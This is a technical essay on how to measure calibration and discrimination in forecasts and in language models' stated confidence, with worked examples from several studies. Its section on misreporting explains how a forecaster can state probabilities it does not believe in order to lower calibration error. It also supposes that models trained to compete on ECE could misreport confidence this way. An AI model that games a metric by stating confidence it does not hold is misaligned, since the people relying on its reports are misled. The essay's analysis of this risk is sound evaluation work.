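Suppose a forecaster assigns 50% confidence to each of 20 independent claims, and each has a 50% chance of being true. Exactly ten will come true only 18% of the time. On average the count differs from ten by 1.76, so the expected gap between stated confidence and observed frequency is 0.088, even though the forecaster made no error. Because expected calibration error (ECE) uses absolute values, chance deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

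For n claims with true chance q, a perfect forecaster's expected gap between stated confidence and observed frequency is about √(2q(1 − q)/(πn)). At 50% confidence, reducing this gap to 0.01 takes about 1,600 settled claims. Dividing the same claims into more groups increases the expected error. With 200 claims spread evenly over the probability scale, a perfect forecaster has an expected ECE of about 0.07 with ten groups and 0.05 with five. However, using fewer groups can let errors in opposite directions cancel inside a group. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify the grouping they choose.

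Expected calibration error (ECE) is biased upward in small samples, and this matters more when outcomes arrive late. An evaluator who calculates ECE every month will tend to see it fall as more forecasts settle, even if the forecaster's calibration never changes. A new model with 100 settled forecasts will also tend to look worse than an equally well calibrated older one with 1,000.

For the conjectures, the bias is too small to matter, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who stated the same 87 probabilities would have an expected ECE of about 0.08, far below 0.513. But if two models had ECEs of 0.08 and 0.11 on 87 problems, the difference would be weak evidence that one is better calibrated than the other.

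An advantage of the squared version is that evaluators can remove its bias. In a group of n independent claims, chance adds q(1 − q)/n to the expected squared gap, and f(1 − f)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of that addition. Subtracting the estimate from each group's squared gap lowers the conjectures' reliability term from 0.267 to about 0.261. The correction does not work for the top band, which has only one outcome, because variance cannot be estimated from a single outcome.

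### Uncertainty bands

If a reliability diagram doesn't show how much variation to expect by chance, readers may mistake random variation for miscalibration. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) cites an earlier argument for adding consistency bars, which show how far the observed frequencies would typically fall from the stated probabilities if those probabilities were right.

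The bars are easy to calculate for the conjectures. Given 42 problems at about 52.5% confidence, a calibrated forecaster would solve between 16 and 28 about 95% of the time. The model solved 2. For the eight problems at about 82.5%, the range is 4 to 8, and the model solved 3. The model also failed the single problem at 90%, but a calibrated forecaster would fail such a problem one time in ten, so the point with the largest gap on the diagram is the only one compatible with good calibration.

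A confidence band instead shows which true success rates are plausible given the results. Khaitan and colleagues report a 95% interval of 5.5% to 18.5% for the overall success rate. The same formula gives 14% to 69% for stated confidence of 80–89%. A mathematician who sees "80%" on this list can therefore conclude that the true success rate is lower, but not whether it is 20% or 60%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses consistency bands by default because they show directly whether chance could explain the distance from the diagonal.

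These calculations assume independent outcomes, which is harder to defend when outcomes arrive late. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must expect to be well calibrated in the long run, but his proof assumes that the forecaster learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, the result can fail. If one election will decide 100 questions in the same direction and a forecaster honestly gives each of them 50%, either all the claims will come true or none will, so the gap will be 0.5, far outside the consistency band for 100 independent claims.

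### Letting the data draw the curve

In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan developed a diagram that does not require the evaluator to choose bands. Their method, isotonic regression, assumes only that claims with higher stated probabilities come true at least as often as claims with lower ones. It starts with a separate group for each stated probability and uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to merge neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls as the stated probability rises.

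Khaitan and colleagues list every stated probability, so we can follow the procedure at the upper end of the scale. The model solved 2 of 9 problems at 70%, 1 of 8 at 75%, 1 of 4 at 80%, 2 of 4 at 85% and 0 of 1 at 90%. The observed frequency falls from 22% to 12.5% between statements of 70% and 75%, so the algorithm merges them into a group with 3 of 17 solved. It also merges statements of 85% and 90%, where the frequency falls from 50% to 0%, into a group with 2 of 5 solved. The resulting curve is at 18% for statements of 70% and 75%, 25% for 80%, and 40% for 85% and 90%.

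Two evaluators who use this method on the same data will draw the same curve. Dimitriadis et al. also show that this curve approaches the true calibration curve as the number of outcomes grows, provided the forecasts and outcomes keep coming from the same distribution.

However, the monotonicity assumption can hide the failures that matter most. The invented model was right on 80% of the claims it made with 80% confidence and on none of those it made with 99% confidence, but the algorithm would merge them all into a flat line at 76%. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* notes that flat stretches indicate a lack of reliability, so an attentive reader would get a warning. They would still have to look at the raw counts to find that every claim at 99% was false.

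Błasiok and Nakkiran replaced groups with smoothing. To estimate the observed frequency at a stated probability of 70%, for example, their method averages the outcomes of all claims, giving the most weight to those stated near 70%. Smooth ECE weights the differences between outcomes and stated probabilities in the same way, then adds up the absolute values of the smoothed differences along the probability scale.

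Smoothing solves a problem with sharp boundaries. Suppose 100 claims are all stated at 50% confidence and half come true, so the ECE is zero. Now move the true claims to 50.1% and the false ones to 49.9%, with a boundary between two bands at 50%. No user would notice the change, but the ECE jumps to 0.499, while smooth ECE hardly moves. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) point out in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that ECE can jump like this whether it uses bands or exact values.

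The evaluator still has to choose a smoothing width. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) uses 0.1 on the probability scale for its diagram, and the result mostly agrees with the banded version. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses 0.05 for language models. For the smooth ECE itself, Błasiok and Nakkiran avoid the choice by using the width that equals the error it produces.

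Their diagram varies the thickness of the curve with the number of nearby statements, which helps readers see where the evidence is thin. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that the diagram doesn't measure sharpness, roughly how well the forecasts separate one event from another. In the paper's experiments, this omission made it hard to choose between two common recalibration methods.

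### The forecaster who always states the base rate

A forecaster who had given every conjecture 10.3% would have an ECE of zero, but the forecasts would not help the mathematician decide where to start. This is the oldest objection to judging forecasts by calibration. Paleka and colleagues illustrate it with a conclave of 100 cardinals who will elect one of themselves pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95.

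| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | Log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every cardinal | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0098 | 0.0085 | 0.032 |

The second forecaster is more useful and does better on both proper scores, but has the worse ECE. Part of that error comes from the small sample, because a group of five cardinals can contain either no pope or one, so its observed frequency could only have been 0% or 20%. That part could disappear over many conclaves. But the first forecaster's ECE would still be zero, so the second could never get a better ECE than the first by knowing more.

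Defenders of calibration can accept this and reply that the measure was never meant to rank forecasters. With a constant forecast of 10.3%, the mathematician would have expected nine solutions from the whole list, which is valuable information when the model's own forecasts implied 54.

Dawid's theorem provides a stronger reply because it covers any set of days chosen without looking at the outcomes, not only the days with a given forecast. We can therefore test whether a forecaster is calibrated on rainy mornings, on Mondays or on questions about elections. A constant forecast usually fails such tests. Of the 92 conjectures that were open when the model stated its probabilities, 46 came from the lesser-known half of the list and 46 from the better-known half. The model solved 8 of the lesser-known conjectures (17%) and 1 of the better-known ones (2%). A constant forecast of 10% would have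 been almost exactly right overall, but too low for the lesser-known conjectures and too high for the better-known ones.

The more subsets a forecaster has to be calibrated on, the harder it is to pass without real knowledge. But each subset then contains fewer settled outcomes, so its observed frequency is less reliable. Evaluators also need to choose the subsets in advance, because anyone who can pick them afterwards can make any forecaster fail.

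*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may trust a precise figure too much even if the model is well calibrated overall. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together.

### Lowering the error by misreporting

Calibration errors, unlike proper scores, can give forecasters a reason to state a probability they don't believe. A calibration measure is truthful if forecasters who know the true probabilities minimise their expected error by stating them. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of this property in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* and found that the existing measures were far from truthful.

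The simplest example uses blocks of three events: a fair coin landing heads, an event that never happens and one that always does. An honest forecaster gives them probabilities of 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the coin will rarely land heads exactly 50 times, so the honest forecaster's expected calibration error (ECE) will average about 0.013.

A strategic forecaster can get a calibration error of zero while concealing what they know about one event in every block. After a head, they say 50% for the second event, which they know won't happen. After a tail, they say 0% for the second event and 50% for the third, which they know will happen. Each block then adds one true and one false claim to the 50% group, which keeps the group's observed frequency at 50%. The strategic forecaster's Brier score is 0.167, compared with 0.083 for the honest forecaster.

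Dawid had anticipated this kind of cheating and thought it could succeed only to a limited extent, because tests on arbitrary subsets would expose it. In this example, testing the second events alone is enough, because none of them happens and the strategic forecaster gives them an average probability of 25%.

The trick also requires the forecaster to see one outcome before making the next statement, so a model that states all its probabilities before any outcome settles can't use it. Another way to cheat requires no feedback. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers events whose true probabilities are all different and spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If the evaluator groups claims by exact number, every honest statement is alone in its group and differs from the outcome by at least one third, but a forecaster who says 50% every time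 has an error close to zero. The paper proves that replacing all forecasts with their average never increases the error on any of the standard calibration measures, whatever the outcomes.

Qiao and Zhao show in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) that forecasters can also get a better (lower) score on one measure based on decision-makers' losses by pretending to be less certain than they are.

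Researchers have since designed measures that resist these strategies. Haghtalab and colleagues calculate a smoothed calibration error on a random selection of the forecasts. Because forecasters don't know which past misses will count, they gain little by compensating for them, and honest forecasts have an error within a constant factor of the lowest achievable.

Hartline and colleagues give a calibration measure that is exactly truthful when all forecasts precede the outcomes. It splits the forecasts at a random cut-off between 0 and 1. On each side, it subtracts the number of true claims from the sum of the stated probabilities and squares the difference. It then adds the two squares, divides by N², and averages over all possible cut-offs.

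If the claims are independent and claim i has true probability qᵢ, the expected square on each side is the square of the total reporting error plus the sum of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) for the claims on that side. Added over both sides, the second term is the same however the forecaster distributes the claims, so the forecaster controls only the reporting error, and honesty makes it zero. The usual squared calibration error divides each group's square by the size of the group. Chance then adds more to the expected error when the claims are spread over many groups, so a forecaster can lower the expected error by stating one number for everything.

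However, honest forecasting lowers the expected error only slightly. With 100 events whose probabilities lie between one third and two thirds, the expected error is 0.0024 for an honest forecaster and 0.0025 for someone who always says 50%. Forecasters no longer score worse for knowing more, but evaluators who want to detect that knowledge would do better with a proper score.

Gokul and colleagues proved in 2026 that, when forecasts are made one after another with feedback, no measure can be exactly truthful if it also separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in large samples. This is because an honest forecaster's record can look badly miscalibrated through bad luck. Suppose a forecaster honestly gives 50% to heads in a long run of coin tosses, and every one lands tails. If the next events are certain to happen, the forecaster can make the record look calibrated by continuing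 to say 50%, but not by honestly saying 100%. Such histories are extremely rare, and Gokul and colleagues also construct measures under which the possible gain from lying shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts. These measures ignore small errors that chance could explain and add a lightly weighted Brier score.

Misreporting occurs only if someone, or some training process, optimizes for a lower calibration error, and there is little sign of that so far. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. If developers start to compete on ECE, they will have an incentive to misreport, and the easiest way will be to move every stated confidence towards the average.

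### Equally calibrated, half as informative

The gap between calibration and knowledge also appears in forecasts of real events. In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) compared language models with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. On 14 September 2026, they selected 150 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and Kalshi that were due to close within two weeks. They excluded questions priced below 10% or above 90%. Of the 150 questions, 109 concerned sports and culture.

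Every two days, the team recorded what four commercial search services returned for each question. Once the outcomes were known, the team showed the models these results in chronological order and asked for a probability at each step. The models could not see the market price. All four models came out before the first question opened, so none could have learned the outcomes in training.

The analysis covers the 144 questions that had settled. The Brier scores below are for the last forecast before each event:

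| Forecaster | Brier score | On the correct side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 59.7% |
| Market price | 0.176 | 71.9% |

Tao and colleagues averaged the four models' forecasts and applied Murphy's decomposition. The average was as well calibrated as the market, and its probabilities were spread as widely, but its resolution, which reflects discrimination, was about half the market's.

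The Brier scores over all forecast dates are consistent with this. Of the settled questions, 46.5% ended in "yes", so always stating that base rate would score 0.249. The market scored 0.199, an improvement of 0.050, and the models' average scored 0.224, an improvement of 0.025. Calibration error alone would not have shown this difference between the market and the models.

The calibration finding is imprecise. With 144 questions divided into ten equal groups, even a perfect forecaster would average an ECE of about 0.09, so a real difference of several points between the models and the market could go unnoticed. Averaging also hid a serious error by Claude Sonnet 5, which gave probabilities near 5% to events that happened 38% of the time.

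Tao and colleagues asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to read the outcomes and explain the cases where the models did much worse than the market. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had not seen as to information they had misread. Gemini was also one of the four forecasters, so the diagnosis is tentative, but some cases are clear. For one album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales, while the market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%. The album sold 61,000. A model without access to sales tracking could be perfectly calibrated on such questions and still be unable to distinguish this album from those that sell poorly.

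## The case for correlation and ranking measures

Someone with time to attempt only ten of the conjectures on a model's list must choose which ten. The choice is the same whether the model gives the most promising problem 80% or 8%, as long as it gives the others lower numbers. Supporters of correlation and ranking measures therefore ask whether the model is right more often when it states higher confidence. They argue that an evaluator with a record of past outcomes can correct numbers that are too high, but can't add information that the numbers lack.

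*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates the argument with two invented models. Model A states 90% for every answer and gets 90% right. Model B gets 80% right, stating 95% when its answer is correct and 60% when it is wrong. Model A has an ECE of zero and Model B an ECE of 0.16, yet only Model B's confidence helps a reader find the wrong answers. Recalibration leaves Model A's Brier score at 0.09, but it changes Model B's 95% to 100% and its 60% to 0%, which gives Model B a perfect score of 0.

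Recalibration is limited because it uses only the stated number, so it gives the same correction to any two claims with the same number. *A Survey of Calibration Process for Black-Box LLMs* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is 95% confident in a wrong diagnosis of a rare disease when 40% would be appropriate. Recalibration can lower that 95% only by also lowering every other 95% the model states, including those for correct diagnoses.

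The loss of information can be severe. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) had twelve open models write long answers to science and mathematics questions and then state their confidence. The models mostly used a few high numbers. For models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, stated confidence had no visible relation to accuracy.

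### From Pearson's r to AUROC

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, is the covariance of p and y divided by the product of their standard deviations, s_p and s_y. When y is always 0 or 1, this simplifies to

r = (m₁ − m₀)s_y/s_p,

where m₁ is the average confidence in true claims and m₀ the average confidence in false ones. For the 87 conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues scored, the model's average confidence was 70.0% for the problems it solved and 60.7% for the others, which gives r = 0.26.

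Halving every probability or subtracting ten points from each leaves Pearson's r unchanged, as does any other linear transformation with a positive slope. Squaring the probabilities would change r but keep their order. Spearman's coefficient would not change, because it applies Pearson's formula to ranks, with tied claims sharing their average rank.

Other measures count pairs of one true and one false claim. The 9 solved and 78 unsolved conjectures form 702 such pairs. The solved problem had the higher confidence in 463 pairs and the lower in 162, and the two were tied in 77. AUROC counts each tie as half a success:

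AUROC = (463 + 77/2)/702 = 0.714.

Goodman and Kruskal's gamma leaves out the ties:

gamma = (463 − 162)/(463 + 162) = 0.48.

Kendall's tau-b has the same numerator as gamma, but its denominator is the square root of 702 × 3,182. Of all 3,741 pairs of problems, 3,182 have different stated probabilities.

| Measure | Conjectures | If the nine highest-rated problems had been the ones solved | No association | Unchanged by |
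|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0 | Linear transformations with a positive slope |
| Spearman's coefficient | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0 | Any strictly increasing transformation |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0 | Any strictly increasing transformation |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | 0.48 | 1 | 0 | Any strictly increasing transformation |
| AUROC | 0.714 | 1 | 0.5 | Any strictly increasing transformation |

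A tau-b of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.714 describe the same ordering here, although the tau-b looks much worse. With yes-or-no outcomes, Spearman's coefficient and tau-b each equal the difference between AUROC and one half, multiplied by a factor that depends on the base rate and the ties. They add no information to AUROC on a single set of claims, and neither can reach 1 here even with a perfect ordering.

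Gamma can reach 1 too easily because it ignores ties. Suppose half of 100 claims are true, and a model states 60% for one true claim and 50% for all the others. Gamma is 1 because no pair is in the wrong order, whereas AUROC is 0.51. Gamma is therefore a poor choice for models that repeat a few round numbers.

Pearson's r depends strongly on the base rate, the share of claims that are true. Suppose a model's confidence in true claims and its confidence in false ones follow bell curves of equal width, with means one standard deviation apart. AUROC is 0.76 at every base rate, but r is 0.45 when half the claims are true, 0.29 when a tenth are, and 0.10 when a hundredth are. So a model may have a lower r on open conjectures than on school exercises even if it separates true claims from false ones equally well in both.

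AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate in this way, but it does depend on which claims are in the set. If the list had also contained 87 hopeless problems, all rated at 1% and all unsolved, AUROC would have risen from 0.71 to 0.86, even though the model would be no better at choosing among the problems anyone would consider attempting.

### Rank-calibration error and meta-d′

Rank-calibration error tests whether claims with higher confidence come true more often. An evaluator groups claims by confidence and finds the fraction of each group that came true. For each claim, the evaluator then calculates the share of all claims with the same or lower confidence, and the share of all claims in groups where the same or a smaller fraction came true. The error is the average absolute difference between the two shares.

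For the five bands of conjectures, the rank-calibration error is about 0.02, compared with an ECE of 0.513. The success rate rises from each band to the next until the single failure at 90%. Like AUROC, rank-calibration error does not change under a strictly increasing transformation. However, it does not measure how much the frequencies differ, so groups that come true 10%, 11% and 12% of the time can score as well as groups at 5%, 50% and 95%. It is also zero for a forecaster who always states the same number, even if that number is badly wrong.

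Meta-d′ comes from experimental psychology. Participants choose between two alternatives, such as whether a faint signal was present or absent, and then rate their confidence in the choice. Researchers use d′ to measure how well a participant distinguishes the alternatives. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves that represent the participant's evidence under each alternative. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the participant's pattern of confidence ratings. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ therefore estimates how much of the information behind the choices the ratings also reflect. Meta-d′ depends only on the order of the ratings, so replacing them with other numbers in the same order doesn't change it.

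Cacioli used this ratio for language models in an earlier version of the study and then abandoned it. A model that answers an open-ended question doesn't choose between two fixed alternatives, so d′ has no clear meaning. If we treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the alternatives, both quantities come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which keeps their ratio close to 1 by construction. The conjecture study has the same difficulty, because the model listed only problems it expected to solve. Meta-d′ is better suited to yes-or-no forecasts in which the model first chooses an answer and then rates its confidence.

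Cacioli's replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. It is zero if confidence is uninformative. Cacioli applied it to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 trivia questions, using their token probabilities instead of stated confidence. The least accurate model, a version of Llama 3 without instruction training, answered 47.8% correctly and had the most informative confidence, with a share of 0.30 and an AUROC of 0.85. The most accurate, Gemma 2, answered 62.7% correctly and had the least informative confidence, with a share of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.76. On another question set, the rank correlation between accuracy and this share was zero. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a more accurate model's confidence can be worse at distinguishing its correct answers from its mistakes.

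The ranking of the four models also depended on how the answers were graded, because a ranking measure doesn't separate a model's poor judgement from a grader's mistakes. Cacioli's automatic grader missed 53% of one model's correct answers because it often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. After the grading was corrected, Mistral's confidence fell from the most informative of the four to the third most informative.

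### Murphy's 1988 identity

In 1988 Allan Murphy published an identity that connects Pearson's r with the Brier score. Write p̄ for the average stated probability and ȳ for the base rate. Expanding the square in the Brier score gives

mean (p − y)² = (p̄ − ȳ)² + s_p² + s_y² − 2r s_p s_y.

The variance s_y² is also the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the base rate. Dividing by it, subtracting the result from 1 and completing the square gives the skill relative to that forecaster:

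Brier skill = r² − (r − s_p/s_y)² − ((p̄ − ȳ)/s_y)².

The r² term is the skill the stated probabilities would have after the best possible linear correction. The middle term is a penalty for the wrong spread, and it is zero when s_p = r s_y, that is, when the probabilities vary exactly as much as their correlation with the outcomes justifies. The last term is a penalty for being too confident or too cautious on average.

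For the conjectures, p̄ = 0.617, ȳ = 0.103, s_p = 0.108 and s_y = 0.305:

| Term | Contribution to skill |
|---|---|
| Association, r² | +0.068 |
| Wrong spread | −0.009 |
| Wrong average level | −2.842 |
| Brier skill | −2.78 |

These figures come from the individual stated probabilities. The band averages give r = 0.27 and contributions of 0.075, −0.006 and −2.84, so the skill is still about −2.8.

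Supporters of ranking measures can point out that more than 99% of the penalty arises because the stated probabilities are too high on average. An evaluator could correct this by subtracting 51 points from each of them. A few of the results would then be negative, but the best straight-line correction also reduces the spread of the probabilities, which makes this easy to fix.

However, the r² term is small, so the model's numbers add little once their average level is corrected. The best straight-line correction would reduce the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.086, compared with 0.093 for always stating the base rate. Like recalibration by band, this correction leaves the model's numbers only slightly better than a constant, even though it is fitted to outcomes that are already known.

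### Choosing which conjectures to attempt

The ranking may still have been useful. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (23.5%) and 5 of the 70 it rated lower (7.1%). A mathematician who picked 17 of the problems at random would expect to include fewer than two of the nine that the model solved.

The difference also appears at two other cut-offs besides 75%. At 70% or more, the model solved 6 of 26 problems, compared with 3 of 61 below 70%. At 80% or more, it solved 3 of 9, compared with 6 of 78 below 80%.

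Success rates can differ threefold between two groups of problems while the Brier score improves only slightly, because most of the problems in both groups remain unsolved. Knowing that one group has a 24% chance of success and the other a 7% chance adds little for someone who has to state a probability for every problem, but it can help someone who will attempt only 17 problems find more than twice as many solutions.

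The evidence for the ranking is weak, though. A random choice of 17 problems would include at least four of the nine solutions about 7% of the time. That calculation treats the problems as independent, but several shared a proof. Khaitan and colleagues allowed for this by resampling related problems together, using all 92 problems that were open when the model stated its probabilities. The 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value for a random order.

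Eight of the nine solutions came from the lesser-known half of the list, so they also checked whether the model had simply rated that half higher. AUROC within that half was 0.73, so the difference between the halves is not the whole explanation. In the better-known half it was 0.17, but that figure depends on a single solved problem, which the model had rated at 50%.

Even with a reliable ranking, the mathematician would not know whether to start. If each attempt takes a week and a solution is worth three weeks of work, an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above one third. The 17 highest-rated problems had a success rate of 23.5%, so attempting them would have lost time on average. AUROC could be the same whether the model had solved only a few of its problems or almost all of them, because it depends only on how the model ranked the solved problems against the unsolved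 ones.

### How many outcomes recalibration needs

An evaluator can correct a model's stated confidence afterwards only if enough past outcomes are available. If the evaluator estimates a success rate q from m independent outcomes, the expected squared error is q(1 − q)/m. This error adds the same amount to the expected Brier score.

Correcting the average level of confidence takes few outcomes. With 20 past conjectures like these, an evaluator who replaced the model's numbers with the observed success rate would expect a Brier score of about 0.097. The original numbers scored 0.351, so the replacement would remove almost all of the excess over 0.093. But this correction does not use the model's stated confidence in individual problems.

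Using those numbers takes more outcomes, because the evaluator has to estimate a separate success rate for each band. If past problems were spread over the bands in the same way, estimating these rates would add about 0.475/n to the Brier score, where n is the number of past outcomes. The bands could improve on a constant by at most 0.010, or about 0.006 after allowing for chance. Recalibrating by band would therefore need roughly 40 to 70 past outcomes to beat stating the overall success rate, and 400 to 700 to keep nine tenths of the gain.

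A straight-line correction needs fewer outcomes because it estimates only a level and a slope. For the conjectures, it would need roughly 20 to beat the overall success rate and somewhat fewer than 200 to keep nine tenths of its gain. This reduction depends on the assumption that the true success rate rises in a straight line with stated confidence, which a few dozen outcomes are too few to test.

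Long lead times make recalibration difficult. To recalibrate three-year forecasts, an evaluator needs outcomes for forecasts made at least three years ago, and developers will probably have replaced the model that made them. Corrections learned from the old model may be wrong for the new one. Recalibrating on short-term questions avoids the wait but assumes that the model is equally overconfident about next week and about 2029.

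### Similar correlations, different accuracy

A measure that ignores the average level of confidence cannot detect uniform overconfidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) provides an example. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered an exam question about happiness by hand. Lee showed the three texts to six language models and asked them to match each text to an age and gender and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer and the 45-year-old the most casual, so anyone who associates formal writing with age would guess wrong.

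In the table, accuracy and average confidence come from sessions in which the models saw the texts with no explanation of where they came from. The standard deviations and correlations also include sessions with three other versions of the instructions.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Standard deviation of confidence | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 7.0 points | 0.12 |
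| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 5.7 points | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 12.6 points | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 8.0 points | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 7.6 points | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 5.2 points | 0.02 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 both have correlations near zero. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within about a point of its accuracy, while DeepSeek V4's was 65 points too high. The correlations don't show that anyone relying on the stated confidence would be far worse off with DeepSeek V4.

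DeepSeek V4's confidence also barely varied. A narrow range alone does not weaken the correlation (r), because r doesn't change when all the differences shrink in proportion. A model that stated 88% for every correct answer and 87% for every wrong one would have r = 1. Lee's argument that a model with nearly constant confidence cannot produce a strong correlation is therefore true only if the confidence is exactly constant, in which case r is undefined. Nearly constant confidence does usually give a weak correlation, because the remaining differences are mostly noise or rounding.

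A correlation near zero therefore has several possible explanations. The model may be unable to detect its mistakes, or it may detect them but state nearly the same number every time. The claims may also be equally difficult, so that even a well-informed forecaster has no reason to vary the number. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the spread penalty in Murphy's identity is zero and r equals s_p/s_y, so a low r only means that the stated probabilities are close together.

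The negative correlations are weaker evidence than their significance tests suggest. Each model judged the same three texts many times, so r partly reflects whether the model was more confident about a text it usually got wrong. The answers within a session also depend on each other, because mislabeling one text forces at least one more error. Lee acknowledges both limits and presents the work as a case study. The study shows that higher confidence can accompany wrong answers on texts chosen to mislead, but not how often that happens elsewhere.

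### Correlations calculated from averages

Müller and colleagues report a statistic they call calibration correlation, which is Pearson's r between the midpoint of each confidence bin and the accuracy of the answers in it. Every non-empty bin counts equally. They use the statistic to compare stated confidence with other methods, including one that asks the model the same question ten times and measures how often the answers agree.

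Despite its name, this statistic doesn't measure calibration. Suppose a model's stated probabilities are spread evenly over ten bins with midpoints from 5% to 95%, and its accuracy in each bin is one tenth of the midpoint. The correlation is exactly 1, even though the model's ECE is about 0.45. No uniform exaggeration lowers the correlation, because r is unchanged by increasing linear transformations.

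Averaging also makes the association look much stronger than it is for individual claims. Without the single conjecture rated at 90%, the correlation between the midpoints and success rates of the four remaining bands is 0.93, but the correlation between stated probability and outcome for the same 86 problems is only 0.28. Averaging a problem's outcome with those of 41 others hides most of the uncertainty about whether the model will solve that particular problem.

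Another problem is that the correlation between bands weights every band equally. Restoring the conjecture at 90% lowers this correlation from 0.93 to 0.24, because one failed attempt then counts as much as 42 problems in the lowest band. The correlation for individual problems falls only from 0.28 to 0.26.

A low calibration correlation suggests that accuracy doesn't rise steadily with confidence. Müller and colleagues also publish reliability diagrams, ECE and AUROC, so their readers can check whether stated confidence matches accuracy as well as whether the two rise together. But a high calibration correlation reported on its own is compatible with almost any amount of overconfidence.

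### Coding agents: better ordering, worse calibration

Kaddour and colleagues measured both qualities on 100 software tasks that each required an agent to modify an existing program. They used three methods to ask each model for the chance that an agent built on it would succeed. In the first, the model inspected the code before any attempt. In the other two, it saw the finished changes and, before giving its estimate, either judged whether they were correct or searched for bugs.

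| Model and success rate | Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | Ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | Search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the attempt | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | Ordinary review | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | Search for bugs | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the attempt | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
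| | Ordinary review | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | Search for bugs | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Searching for bugs gave the best ECE for GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. It also gave the best AUROC for Gemini 3 Pro and tied for the best for Claude Opus 4.5, but for GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates made before the attempt had the best AUROC. The two measures conflicted more clearly when the team took the higher of two estimates, one made before the attempt and one after ordinary review. This gave the best AUROC of any method for GPT-5.2-Codex (0.68) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.65), but also the worst ECE (0.44 and 0.46).

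The differences in AUROC are uncertain. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and from 0.46 to 0.70 after ordinary review. Surprisingly, all three models had a higher AUROC before the attempt than after ordinary review, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. On one task, the model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the proposed code, it gave 82%, but the code failed.

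The team also tested whether searching for bugs improved the models' judgement or only made them less confident. Searching lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by an average of 11 points for successful attempts and 12 points for failed ones. Lowering both by about the same amount improves calibration when a model is overconfident, but it does not help separate successes from failures. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 8 points for successes and 16 for failures, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 5 and 18. The larger drops for failures suggest better discrimination, although the difference was not statistically significant for either model.

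For GPT-5.2-Codex, recalibration reduced the ECE of ordinary review from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 from searching for bugs. The team used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past estimates and outcomes. They do not mention testing the curve on separate tasks, so the 0.01 may be too optimistic. An increasing curve keeps the estimates in the same order, which leaves the AUROC at 0.58, so recalibration would not help someone choose which code to check.

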